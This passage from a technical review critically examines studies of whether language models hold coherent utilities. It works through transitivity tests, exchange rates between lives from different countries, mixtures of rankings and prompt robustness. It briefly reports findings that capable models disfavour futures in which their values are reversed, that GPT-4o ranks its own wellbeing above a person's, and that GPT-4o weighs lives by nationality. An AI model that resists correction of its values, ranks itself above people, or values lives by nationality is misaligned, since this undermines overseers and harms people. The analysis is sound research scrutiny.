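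The team tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others by writing 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. If promotion is worth 1 and leaving is worth −1, working hard is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working hard is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The team found the end-state values that best fit all four of a model's utilities and measured the remaining error, which was lower for models with higher MMLU scores. When the team used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the error stayed high and its correlation with MMLU was only 0.134.

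Mazeika and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end. Whether it supports that claim depends on whether the questions stated the probabilities, which the paper doesn't make clear. If they did, an agent that valued hard work only for its results should have valued it less when told that it made promotion unlikely, so the poor fit counts against the claim. If they didn't, the test shows that the model's ranking of four sentences matches how the world usually works. A model could learn that ranking from reading many stories in which hard work leads to success.

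In the last test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The most capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. If there were ten paintings to choose from, a random choice would match 10% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence that the rankings extend beyond questions answered with "A" or "B", though it still tests only what models say they would do.

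The team also asked about futures in which the model's preferences had reversed. More capable models tend to rank a future lower the larger the reversal, and the correlation between the "corrigibility score" for these rankings and MMLU is −0.64. Agents that protect their values would answer this way, whether the values come from one utility function or from several shards. But noise could produce the same trend. If a weak model's utilities are mostly noise, the measured sizes of the reversals are too, so they will have little correlation with how the model ranks the futures.

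### What an exchange rate measures

The survey's most widely discussed results are exchange rates between lives. The team asked GPT-4o to compare outcomes in which various numbers of people from various countries are saved from terminal illness. They fitted a utility to each outcome as before, then drew a curve for each country $X$ through the utilities of saving $N$ people:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

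The logarithm means that going from 1 person to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The slope $a_X$ shows how much the model's answers depend on the number of people, and $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person. To find how many people from country $X$ are worth $M$ people from country $Y$, the two utilities are set equal and solved for $N$. If both countries have the same slope $a$, the answer is

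$$\frac{N}{M} = \exp\left(\frac{b_Y - b_X}{a}\right)$$

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the slope of utility against the natural log of the number of people saved were 0.5, that rate would correspond to a utility gap of 1.15 between saving one person from Japan and one from the United States. Halving the gap would lower the exchange rate to about 3 to 1. Halving the slope instead would raise it to 100 to 1. A model whose utility rises slowly with the number of people saved will therefore seem willing to trade many lives for one, even if it only slightly favours one country.

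The authors respond to doubts about the curves by pointing to their close fit, and they exclude any curve with a mean squared error above 0.05. A close fit makes the estimates of $a$ and $b$ more reliable, but a nearly flat curve can also fit closely, so the problem remains.

Critics mainly object that the exchange rate doesn't describe how GPT-4o would act or advise. The survey didn't test whether the model would count one Japanese patient as ten Americans when recommending charities or sharing out medicine. The model only had to say which of two observations it would prefer, and choosing one doesn't imply that the people in the other will die. A reader might prefer the news that a patient was saved in a country with few hospitals, because it suggests that the hospitals there are improving, without thinking that the patient's life is worth more.

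In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. The prompt doesn't set a baseline state of the world, so each model can assume its own. For instance, a model that already believes cancer has been cured might give the news of a cure a low utility. They say they found little distortion in practice. The same uncertainty affects their claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The option that stands for GPT-4o is "You", and a model trained on human writing may take "you" to mean a person.

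Wording can also change the exchange rate. One commenter on the post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* noticed a large difference between the rates for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" and argued that the numbers can't reflect a coherent value, since both phrases describe the same people. Still, a stated bias can matter even if the model never acts on it. Most people would worry about a person who ranked lives by nationality in a survey, even before seeing that person do any harm. To learn whether GPT-4o would act on its ranking, researchers would have to give it a task with lives at stake and vary the nationalities.

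### Decisiveness can look like transitivity

The fall in cycles with capability is the survey's most direct evidence on transitivity, but a model can produce fewer cycles just by answering more decisively. Suppose that a model has a perfect ranking, A over B over C, and picks the higher-ranked option with probability $p$ on every question. If a researcher asks each of the three questions once, the answers form a cycle when only the comparison of A with C goes against the ranking, or when only that comparison agrees with it. The total probability is

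$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 25% when $p$ is 0.5, 21% when it is 0.7, 9% when it is 0.9 and 1% when it is 0.99. The ranking is the same in each case, so the whole drop comes from decisiveness.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is less sensitive to noise, because it uses the majority of 20 answers. If $p$ is 0.7, the majority agrees with the ranking about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. But if $p$ is 0.56, it agrees only about 70% of the time, even if the fit has recovered the ranking perfectly. At that $p$, measured confidence would be 60% and the cycle rate almost 25%. The axes of the paper's graphs start near these values, at 60% for confidence and 65% for accuracy. The weakest models may therefore have had a ranking but expressed it very noisily. A habit of favouring one label, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of indifference, would also hide a ranking.

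Decisiveness alone can't explain why a model has few cycles, because a decisive model can still have many. If a model settled each pair at random and then always stuck to its choice, its confidence would be 100%, but about a quarter of its triples would be cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues note that decisive preferences might be "merely random arrangements". GPT-4o is decisive and also has few cycles, so its choices do have an order. It is unclear whether less capable models lack that order or only express it less clearly.

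They might also switch between several rankings. In the earlier example of an agent that follows one shard at a time, each shard's ranking is perfectly consistent, yet single answers form a cycle 24% of the time. If capable models switch less often, that would fit shard theory's prediction that shards eventually settle on a common policy. But less noise around one ranking would also produce fewer cycles, without any bargaining between shards. The survey's trends are compatible with both explanations.

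Researchers could separate decisiveness from order by comparing models at the same level of confidence. For example, they could raise a capable model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers more random, until its confidence matched a weaker model's. If the two then had the same rate of cycles, decisiveness would be enough to explain the original difference. If the weaker model still had a higher rate, its choices would be less ordered. Asking each question hundreds of times instead of 20 would also show whether the majority choices themselves form cycles.

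Equal noise on every pair doesn't explain GPT-4o's results either. If GPT-4o picked the higher-ranked option 90% of the time on every pair, the majority of 20 answers would almost never go against the ranking, but its fitted utilities mispredict 8% of held-out pairs. Some of these pairs may be near-ties, where a little noise can change the winner. Other mispredictions may come from errors in estimating 1,000 parameters from a limited number of comparisons. The rest could be choices that no single ranking explains, but the accuracy score doesn't measure how many there are.

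### What else changes with a benchmark score

An MMLU score is a poor guide to a model's size. Meta's Llama 2 13B, with 13 billion parameters, scores lower than Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 2 billion. Newer models often score higher at the same size because their developers used better data or trained them for longer. Either difference could also affect coherence. The list also includes seven of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Plotting those seven alone by parameter count would better test the effect of size, but the paper's main graphs combine all the families.

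Some of the correlation could also come from skill at answering lettered questions, since MMLU and the survey both use them. A model that is bad at matching letters to options, or that favours one letter, will score poorly on MMLU and also seem indecisive and incoherent in the survey. The open-ended test doesn't ask for lettered answers, but it still compares the answers with utilities that come from lettered questions.

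More capable models may also answer more consistently because they know more about the things being compared. If the same 23 models had to say which of two objects is heavier, the more capable ones would probably produce fewer cycles, but that wouldn't show that they value heaviness. The survey includes no such control. Its coin-flipper rules out chance as an explanation, but not a general ability to make consistent comparisons. Most people would also find many of the outcomes easy to rank, such as receiving $500,000 over receiving $10, so a model could answer by predicting what people usually prefer.

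Asking models to compare plain facts, such as the weights of objects, would show how much of the trend is specific to preferences. If the rate of cycles fell from 20% to 2% for preferences and by the same amount for weights, that would suggest an improvement in comparisons generally. A much larger fall for preferences than for equally difficult factual questions would strengthen the case that something about values changes with capability. Either way, the capable models would still have a ranking of outcomes, which would be a concern if it were harmful.

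Post-training could also contribute to the trend, since the survey covers only chat models. A larger model may learn its assistant role more thoroughly and therefore answer more consistently.

### From a ranking to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues draw strong conclusions from these results. A diagram in their paper contrasts the view that AI preferences are random and meaningless with their finding that AI systems are acquiring goals and values of their own. The Center for AI Safety, which led the research, describes language models as "optimizing for internally learned values" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*. The conclusion of the paper's first version refers to the emergence of "genuine internal utilities". The NeurIPS version drops the word "genuine", which makes that phrase slightly more cautious.

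A commenter on *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* argues that the survey shows only that models answer some questions somewhat coherently in a limited context. The commenter adds that it is easy to construct experiments in which models violate transitivity, and that no utility function could represent those results. Both sides could be right about different choices, since a utility function can fit the answers to one set of questions but not another.

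Mazeika and colleagues' answer relies on a technical definition. In an appendix to the NeurIPS version, they explain that a utility function is a coordinate system for whatever values an agent holds. On this definition, a model whose answers closely fit a ranking has something close to a utility function, whatever produced the answers. So does the earlier chooser that always takes the option with the shorter description. But most people would also expect a value system to guide what the model does and to stay much the same when the situation changes.

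The paper offers some evidence for this stronger meaning. Besides the open-ended questions, the team report that GPT-4o's utilities stay stable when the wording changes, but shift when the model is given a different role. They also list a limitation that applies to any single ranking. Ordinary utilities can't express a strict rule, such as never killing an innocent person whatever the benefits, because a large enough benefit would always outweigh the killing. Representing the rule would take an infinite negative utility. They therefore write that utilities are necessary but not sufficient for a full account of value.

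## Stricter tests of whether one ranking explains the choices

An accuracy score like GPT-4o's 92% can't distinguish noise from choices that no single ranking explains, so three teams have since tried to separate the two. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) improved an outcome step by step and checked whether models chose it more often. Chawla and colleagues measured how far choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity, then fitted several rankings to the choices at once. Buchanan and Foster changed details of a choice between portfolios that shouldn't affect the answer. All three teams found failures, but many aren't the kind that competing values would produce.

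### Improving one option step by step

If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, it should also prefer a better kayak to the horse. Ajayi and colleagues applied this idea to outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' survey. They kept only outcomes with a quality that can vary by degrees, which excluded sums of money, laws that either pass or don't, and changes with no clearly better direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each remaining outcome, making a "ladder" of seven statements with the original in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked the steps, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

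The team compared every step with the same 30 statements on other subjects, asking each question ten times in each order. For one ladder and one of the 30 statements, this gives seven win rates, $p_1$ to $p_7$, which are the shares of answers that favour the ladder's statement. The curve passes the test, which the team call strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

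Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass. If the fifth rate were 45% instead of 65%, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the outcome on step five less often than the weaker outcome on step four. One answer out of 20 can cause a failure. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a model prefers step five to step four, step five does at least as well as step four against the horse. A failure therefore violates it whenever the model prefers the higher step in a direct comparison, and the models pick the higher step 97.3% of the time on average. But a failure need not be a cycle. If the win rate against the horse drops from 90% at step four to 85% at step five, the model still prefers both steps to the horse. If it drops from 60% to 40%, the model prefers step five to step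 four, step four to the horse, and the horse to step five, which is a cycle. The headline score counts each case as one failed curve.

The average pass rate for curves across the 16 configurations tested is 59.5%, or 62.8% without the one base model. The table shows Opus 4.6 and the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. "Reasoning" means the model works through the question in writing before it answers.

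| Model | Passing, no reasoning | Passing, reasoning | Significant rise, no reasoning | Significant rise, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Mini beats the larger GPT-5.4 Standard with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B passes 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than Standard does with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge with scale. They suggest that distillation (training a small model on a larger model's outputs) might make the small model more coherent than its teacher, but they didn't test this.

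The team ran six models with and without reasoning, and five scored higher with it. The exception was GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, whose score fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Flat curves and awkward sentences

A flat curve passes the test, because the win rate only has to avoid falling. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 50% at every step and a perfect score. The direct comparisons between steps would reveal the problem, since the model would get only half of them right. They wouldn't single out a model whose curve is flat because it is decisive. If a model prefers every version of the kayak to an asteroid strike, its win rate is 100% at all seven steps, and the curve doesn't show how it values better kayaks.

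The test therefore favours decisive models. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the study's highest score but the lowest share of curves with a statistically significant rise, at 58%.

Flatness can't explain all of its lead, though. Out of every 100 of its curves, 80 pass and 42 show no significant rise. Even if all 42 pass, the other 38 passes must come from the 58 rising curves, so at least 66% of the rising curves pass. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, 25 of every 100 curves pass and 86 rise, so at most 29% of the rising curves pass.

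By the same arithmetic, reasoning does more for Nano than flatten its curves, because the pass rate on rising curves goes from at most 29% to at least 46%. For Mini and Standard, the possible ranges for this rate with and without reasoning overlap, so reasoning may only have made those two models more decisive. Mini's lead over Standard may also come from flat curves.

Random variation between answers explains few of the failures. The team set the temperature to 0, so a model gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. Its 20 answers to a question therefore provide little more information than two, one for each order of the options. When the win rate falls between two steps, the change in the statement is the likely cause. The significance tests treat the 20 answers as independent, so they overstate significance, and the bounds above are rough.

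The models do respond to the quality each ladder varies. A curve that only rises or only falls can account for 93% of the variation in a typical set of seven win rates. A simple formula based on the step number also predicts held-out choices well. The models usually rank the steps in the right overall direction but misplace some.

Some of the misplaced steps may come from flaws in the ladders. GPT-5.5 checked for steps that changed something besides the intended quality and cleared all six steps in only 9 of the 146 ladders. The team dropped the 22 worst ladders and kept 115 on which the check was inconclusive. Suppose a sentence about a better kayak also makes it sound heavier. A model might prefer that kayak to the plain one, yet choose it over a horse less often than it chooses the plain one, because weight matters more in the comparison with a horse. This resembles the earlier case in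 which each pair of options activates a different shard, and Ajayi and colleagues offer a similar explanation. But the misplaced step could equally be a reaction to one badly written sentence.

The best hint of competing values is that scores differ by subject. Without reasoning, the models average 38% on personal freedom and 68% on life and species. With reasoning, they average 39% and 89%. Opus 4.6 without reasoning scores 43% on religion and 93% on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would affect all subjects equally, and that models do worst on subjects where the people who wrote their training text disagree.

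The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, with only three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion. Each ladder produces 30 curves from the same seven sentences, so one odd sentence can distort all 30. Noise may also differ between subjects, since a model's choices will vary more where the options are close in value. The study's 29 ladders on US politics would be a much better test of whether disagreement in the training text lowers the score.

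### How large the shortfalls are

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four subjects. One was moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should hit. In the other three, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the more populous of two US cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each subject has 50 items, and the models compared every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. The city and isotope questions have correct answers, so they provide the factual comparison that Mazeika and colleagues' survey lacked.

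To measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the team sort the items by their average win rate and take every set of three, with A highest and C lowest. The shortfall is

$$\max\big(\max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}) - p_{AC},\; 0\big)$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of answers that choose A over B. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the shortfall is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. The team average this over all the triples.

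Even a perfectly coherent but noisy chooser would show some shortfall in a finite sample. To estimate how much, the team fits a curve that predicts each win rate from the difference between the two items' average win rates and never falls as that difference grows. They simulate 1,000 surveys from this curve and compare the simulated shortfalls with the real one. They also repeat the test separately for each combination of wording and order to check that mixing prompts doesn't cause the result.

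Every combination shows more shortfall than the simulations, but the size of the excess varies widely. The median excess across the prompts is 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on moral dilemmas, and 0.02 points for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

The excess isn't consistently larger for questions of value than for questions of fact. All seven models have a larger excess on moral dilemmas than on city populations, as expected if competing values cause it. But five of the six models with figures for both have a larger excess on half-lives than on jokes, even though humour is a matter of taste. The excess may be small for city populations because models know them well, and larger for half-lives because models have to guess.

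### What unequal noise can explain

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the shortfalls, whatever the noise. But their test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item, and as shown earlier, a Thurstone model with unequal noise can violate the strong form. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then A beats B almost 100% of the time, B beats C 54% of the time and A beats C 58% of the time. The shortfall is about 42 points, more than four times the largest median excess in the study, even though the chooser has one fixed set of average utilities.

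The shortfalls therefore don't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which allows unequal noise.

Cycles in the majority choices are stronger evidence, because in any Thurstone model the item with the higher mean wins most of the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It usually sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly prefers to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If those majorities hold up in a larger sample, no set of normally distributed utilities can reproduce them.

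There are 19,600 triples among 50 items, so a single example doesn't show how common such cycles are. The average shortfall doesn't show it either, because it combines cycles with milder violations. It would be more informative to count the majority cycles that are too large to be sampling error, and especially to compare the counts for moral dilemmas and factual questions of similar difficulty.

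### Fitting several rankings at once

The team's own explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. They describe this with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which generates each answer in three steps. First, the model picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Then, with probability $\alpha_k$, it ignores the ranking and flips a fair coin. Otherwise, it chooses between the items by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the scores $\theta_{Ak}$ and $\theta_{Bk}$ that ranking $k$ gives them. The overall probability of choosing A over B is

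$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+\exp(-(\theta_{Ak}-\theta_{Bk}))}\right]$$

Suppose one ranking has a weight of 60% and puts A ahead by 2, while another has a weight of 40% and puts B ahead by 1. Under both, the coin decides 10% of the time. The chance of choosing A is 84% under the first ranking alone and 29% under the second, so under the mixture it is 0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 29% = 62%.

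A mixture can also produce true cycles, even with only two rankings. Suppose a model uses a ranking of A over B over C for 40% of its answers, with gaps of 3 between neighbours, and the reverse ranking for the other 60%, with gaps of only 1. Even if none of its answers are coin flips, it chooses A over B 54% of the time and B over C 54% of the time, but A over C only 47% of the time. The less common ranking prevails between neighbours because its preferences are stronger. The earlier shard example needed three rankings to form a cycle because each ranking settled every pair with certainty.

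The team allow up to five rankings and use a statistical method that gives little weight to rankings the data don't need. They then report an effective number of rankings:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right)$$

It is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. The human answers to the moral dilemmas, for instance, split into rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6. The models' figures are as follows, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure didn't settle properly:

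| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

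A single ranking explains the choices Google's Gemma 4 31B makes about moral dilemmas, but explaining its choices about jokes takes about three, so how well one ranking fits a model can depend on the subject. The number of rankings needed shows no clear trend with model size, though seven models from different families couldn't establish one.

The city-population column is the biggest problem for reading these numbers as counts of value systems. OLMo 3 7B has an effective number of 4.86 there, twice its figure for moral dilemmas, even though which city is larger is a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the US, but DeepSeek-R1 14B places it 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking and 3rd in two others, which have weights of 29% and 12%.

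A single ranking of cities with high uncertainty about Denver could produce a similar pattern. In most cases, the mixture predicts held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But the team didn't compare it with a single Thurstone ranking in which each item has its own variance, which would test whether uncertainty explains the pattern.

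With five rankings allowed, a figure of 4.89 means that the weight is spread almost evenly over all of them. In the team's tests on simulated data, the method worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five, so a figure this close to the limit may mean that the data don't fit a few rankings rather than that the model has five.

An effective number of 1.00 doesn't mean that one ranking explains the choices, either. OLMo 3 7B has that figure for half-lives, yet its excess shortfall there is 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study. Gemma 4 31B has it for moral dilemmas, with an excess of 3.3 points. These violations might come from unequal noise or from influences that depend on which two items the model is comparing, but a mixture of rankings doesn't account for them.

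### Portfolios, labels and a useless third option

Buchanan and Foster found far more consistent choices in a simpler setting. They described each portfolio only by its expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%), and the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. To test transitivity, they took three portfolios at a time. Where a model's first two choices implied an order, they checked whether its third choice agreed. A random choice would agree half the time. Eleven of the twelve models passed between 95.7% and 100% of these checks.

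Claude 4.5 Haiku was the exception, at 85.7%. The researchers had to estimate Haiku's preferences from 25 answers per prompt, so some of its failures may be near-ties where the estimate put the wrong option ahead. But they measured Claude 4.6 Sonnet the same way, and it scored 100%. All these scores use preferences corrected for the position of the options, so a model's raw answers could form more cycles.

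A single formula describes most of the choices. It gives a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ a value of

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model has a positive $\beta$. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 models it is about 0.003, so a portfolio with a return of 18% and a standard deviation of 50% is worth 9.5, more than the 7.1 for a portfolio with 8% and 15%. For Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, it is about 0.011, and the safer portfolio wins easily, by 4.8 to −13.1. In the open-weight models the formula accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected preferences.

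Many of these choices involve a tradeoff between return and risk, and each model makes it at a fairly steady rate. An agent with one utility function would behave this way, but so would an agent with two shards while the context keeps their weights fixed. Portfolios are also an easy case, because the model only has to weigh two numbers in the same format every time, whereas in the ladders and moral dilemmas it has to decide which features matter.

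The position of the options still affects the answers. The strong preference for one label between two identical portfolios is the clearest case of an answering habit in any of these studies, because values can't explain a choice between identical options. The label can also decide the outcome of real choices when the options are close.

Another test adds a third portfolio that has a lower return and more risk than either of the first two. Nobody should want it, and its presence shouldn't change the odds between the other two. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster score it as

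$$I = \frac{2}{1+\exp(|D|)}$$

where $D$ is the change in the log odds of A over B. A score of 1 means no change. The average scores run from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, and a score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15.

That score may overstate the failure, because it depends heavily on how decisive the model is. When one portfolio is worth five more than another, the fitted formula puts the odds of Gemma 4 choosing the better one at about 1,650 to 1. If the third option cut those odds by a factor of 15, they would still be over 100 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B would choose the better portfolio only about 55% of the time even without a third option, so it has little preference to disturb. On the formula's value scale, the typical shift is about 2 for Gemma 4 and about 4 for Llama, which reverses their order. These figures are rough because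 they come from average scores. Still, among the seven open-weight models, more decisive models have lower scores, with only one pair out of order.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both failures, because models with a strong label bias also tend to do badly when a third option appears. But across all twelve models, the two scores are only weakly correlated, at about 0.24. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, has an extreme label bias but one of the better scores for ignoring the third option.

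The shift could therefore be partly a response to what the third portfolio contains. A very risky one might make the models pay more attention to risk and favour the safer of the other two. Researchers could test this by adding a useless option that is bad mainly because of its risk, then one that is bad mainly because of its low return. If the odds moved in opposite directions, the models would be changing the weight they give to risk, as shard theory would predict. If the odds moved the same way, a habit triggered by longer menus would be the better explanation.

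### The case for competing values

Moral dilemmas remain the most promising place to look for competing values, because their rankings can be read as moral views. The human answers show a clear split. The ranking with a weight of 59% favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The one with 26% favors sparing doctors, executives and people who obey the law over children and pregnant women. But the data pool many people's answers, so the split may only show that different people hold different views.

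The results for the models are less clear. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the more common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order. Gemma 3 12B splits its answers between two main rankings and matches neither human view. One of its rankings spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a pushchair. Chawla and colleagues couldn't find a clear moral interpretation of Gemma 3's rankings, and they acknowledge they haven't checked the fitted rankings against anything else, such as a model's written reasoning or internal activity.

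Some of the rankings may also be specific to particular prompts. The counts pool all four wordings, two of which give the model a role, such as a professional comedian in the jokes task. If the model ranks jokes differently as a comedian than as the default assistant, the fit could produce two rankings even though the model uses only one under each prompt. Separating the wordings didn't remove the shortfalls, but it might reduce the number of rankings.

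The number of rankings matters less for shard theory than whether the context predicts which one a model uses. The fitted mixture can't show this, because it draws a ranking at random for each answer.

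## Experiments that change wording, answer format or role

To learn whether the context predicts which ranking a model uses, researchers have to keep the options the same and change the context. Ajayi and colleagues did the opposite with their ladders, which changed the options. The experiments on context seem to disagree, largely because each team changed something different. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's utilities hardly change when the wording does, while later teams report that a new answer format or a new task can reorder a model's preferences.

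### Irrelevant and meaningful changes

Some changes to a prompt are irrelevant to the choice, such as swapping the order of the options, relabelling them, adding a typo or rephrasing the question. If the model's choice changes anyway, its answer is a poor measure of whatever values it has. Other changes are meaningful because they alter the role the model plays, the task, the audience or the stakes, and a different choice may then be reasonable. For example, a doctor might recommend caution to patients but go rock climbing at weekends without being confused about risk.

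Only meaningful changes to a prompt test shard theory directly. Training may have rewarded different choices in programming tasks than in chats, so a model's preferences could differ between the two. But moving a kayak from option A to option B should not affect a value about kayaks.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases aren't evidence of failure if a reader could fairly take the paraphrases to mean different things. For example, the survey of lives from different countries originally asked which of two observations the model prefers. One critic re-ran it with the released code and spelled out that the people in the other option die. GPT-4o's exchange rates fell from about 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. Defenders of the survey reply that the two versions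 describe different states of the world, so the utilities should differ. If so, GPT-4o wasn't being inconsistent, but the original figures also didn't measure how many lives from one group it would trade for a life from another.

### Seven languages and a software log

Mazeika and colleagues tested five kinds of change on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They asked the questions in Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish as well as English. They altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They rephrased the question, for instance as "Which of these choices would you select?" They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also put the question after a long software log containing code, a bug report and a proposed fix. After each change they fitted the utilities again and compared them with the other sets of utilities.

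They report high correlations for all five changes in both models. Their baseline is a set of randomly generated utilities, which shows that two arbitrary rankings wouldn't correlate this well. That is a low bar when the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, because any model that dislikes disasters and likes money will clear it. Suppose the utilities of five outcomes change as follows:

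| Outcome | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| You receive a horse | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| You receive a pet parrot | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| You receive $500,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The order of the three modest gifts has reversed, but the correlation between the columns is 0.997 because the asteroid and the money account for nearly all the variation and haven't changed.

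For a large survey, a formula gives the share of pairs that change order. If the two sets of utilities are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the share is

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.95 means that about 10% of pairs reverse, or some 12,600 of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes. Close pairs reverse much more often. Two outcomes that differ by a tenth of a standard deviation under the first wording switch order under the second 41% of the time, compared with less than 2% for outcomes a full standard deviation apart. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o will still prefer a kayak to an asteroid when asked in Korean, but much weaker evidence that it will still value Japanese lives above American ones.

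The software log tests something closer to a meaningful change, but only weakly, because the model finishes with the bug before it gets an unrelated question about the state of the world. Its answer doesn't have to serve the programming task. Mazeika and colleagues also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes while revealing a log in ten stages. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted slopes lie between −0.06 and 0.07, which they describe as minimal drift. If those are changes per stage, the steepest would add up to about 0.6 by the end, which isn't negligible when most utilities lie between −3 and 3. The checks cover only two models, both from OpenAI, so they can't show whether utilities become more robust with capability.

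### Always answering "A"

When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" whatever order the options are in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues found that this order effect is rarer in larger models, so sensitivity to at least one irrelevant change shrinks with scale. They interpret the remaining order effect as a way of expressing indifference, much as a person who doesn't mind might tick the first box.

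In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money, with the options listed in both orders. It takes the car over $1,000 and takes $10,000 over the car in both orders, but at $3,000 it answers "A" both times. They also found that averaging the two orders makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better across many models.

The improvement in prediction isn't conclusive, because averaging would also help if the models were simply biased towards one label. In the earlier example with a kayak advantage of 1 and a label advantage of 3, the model usually answers "A" in both orders even though it prefers the kayak.

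Slightly improving one option would distinguish between the explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it instead answers "A" in both orders at every sum from $2,000 to $5,000, it can't be indifferent between the car and each of those sums, because it presumably prefers $5,000 to $2,000. Either a label bias is obscuring its preference, or it doesn't rank the car against sums in that range.

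The probabilities of the two labels could then help distinguish a hidden preference from an incomplete ranking. With a hidden preference, the money would become steadily more likely to be chosen as the sum rises, even while "A" stays ahead. If the probabilities stayed flat until about $5,000 and then jumped, that would suggest a gap in the ranking. The published sums are too far apart to tell which pattern occurs.

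### Adding a neutral answer

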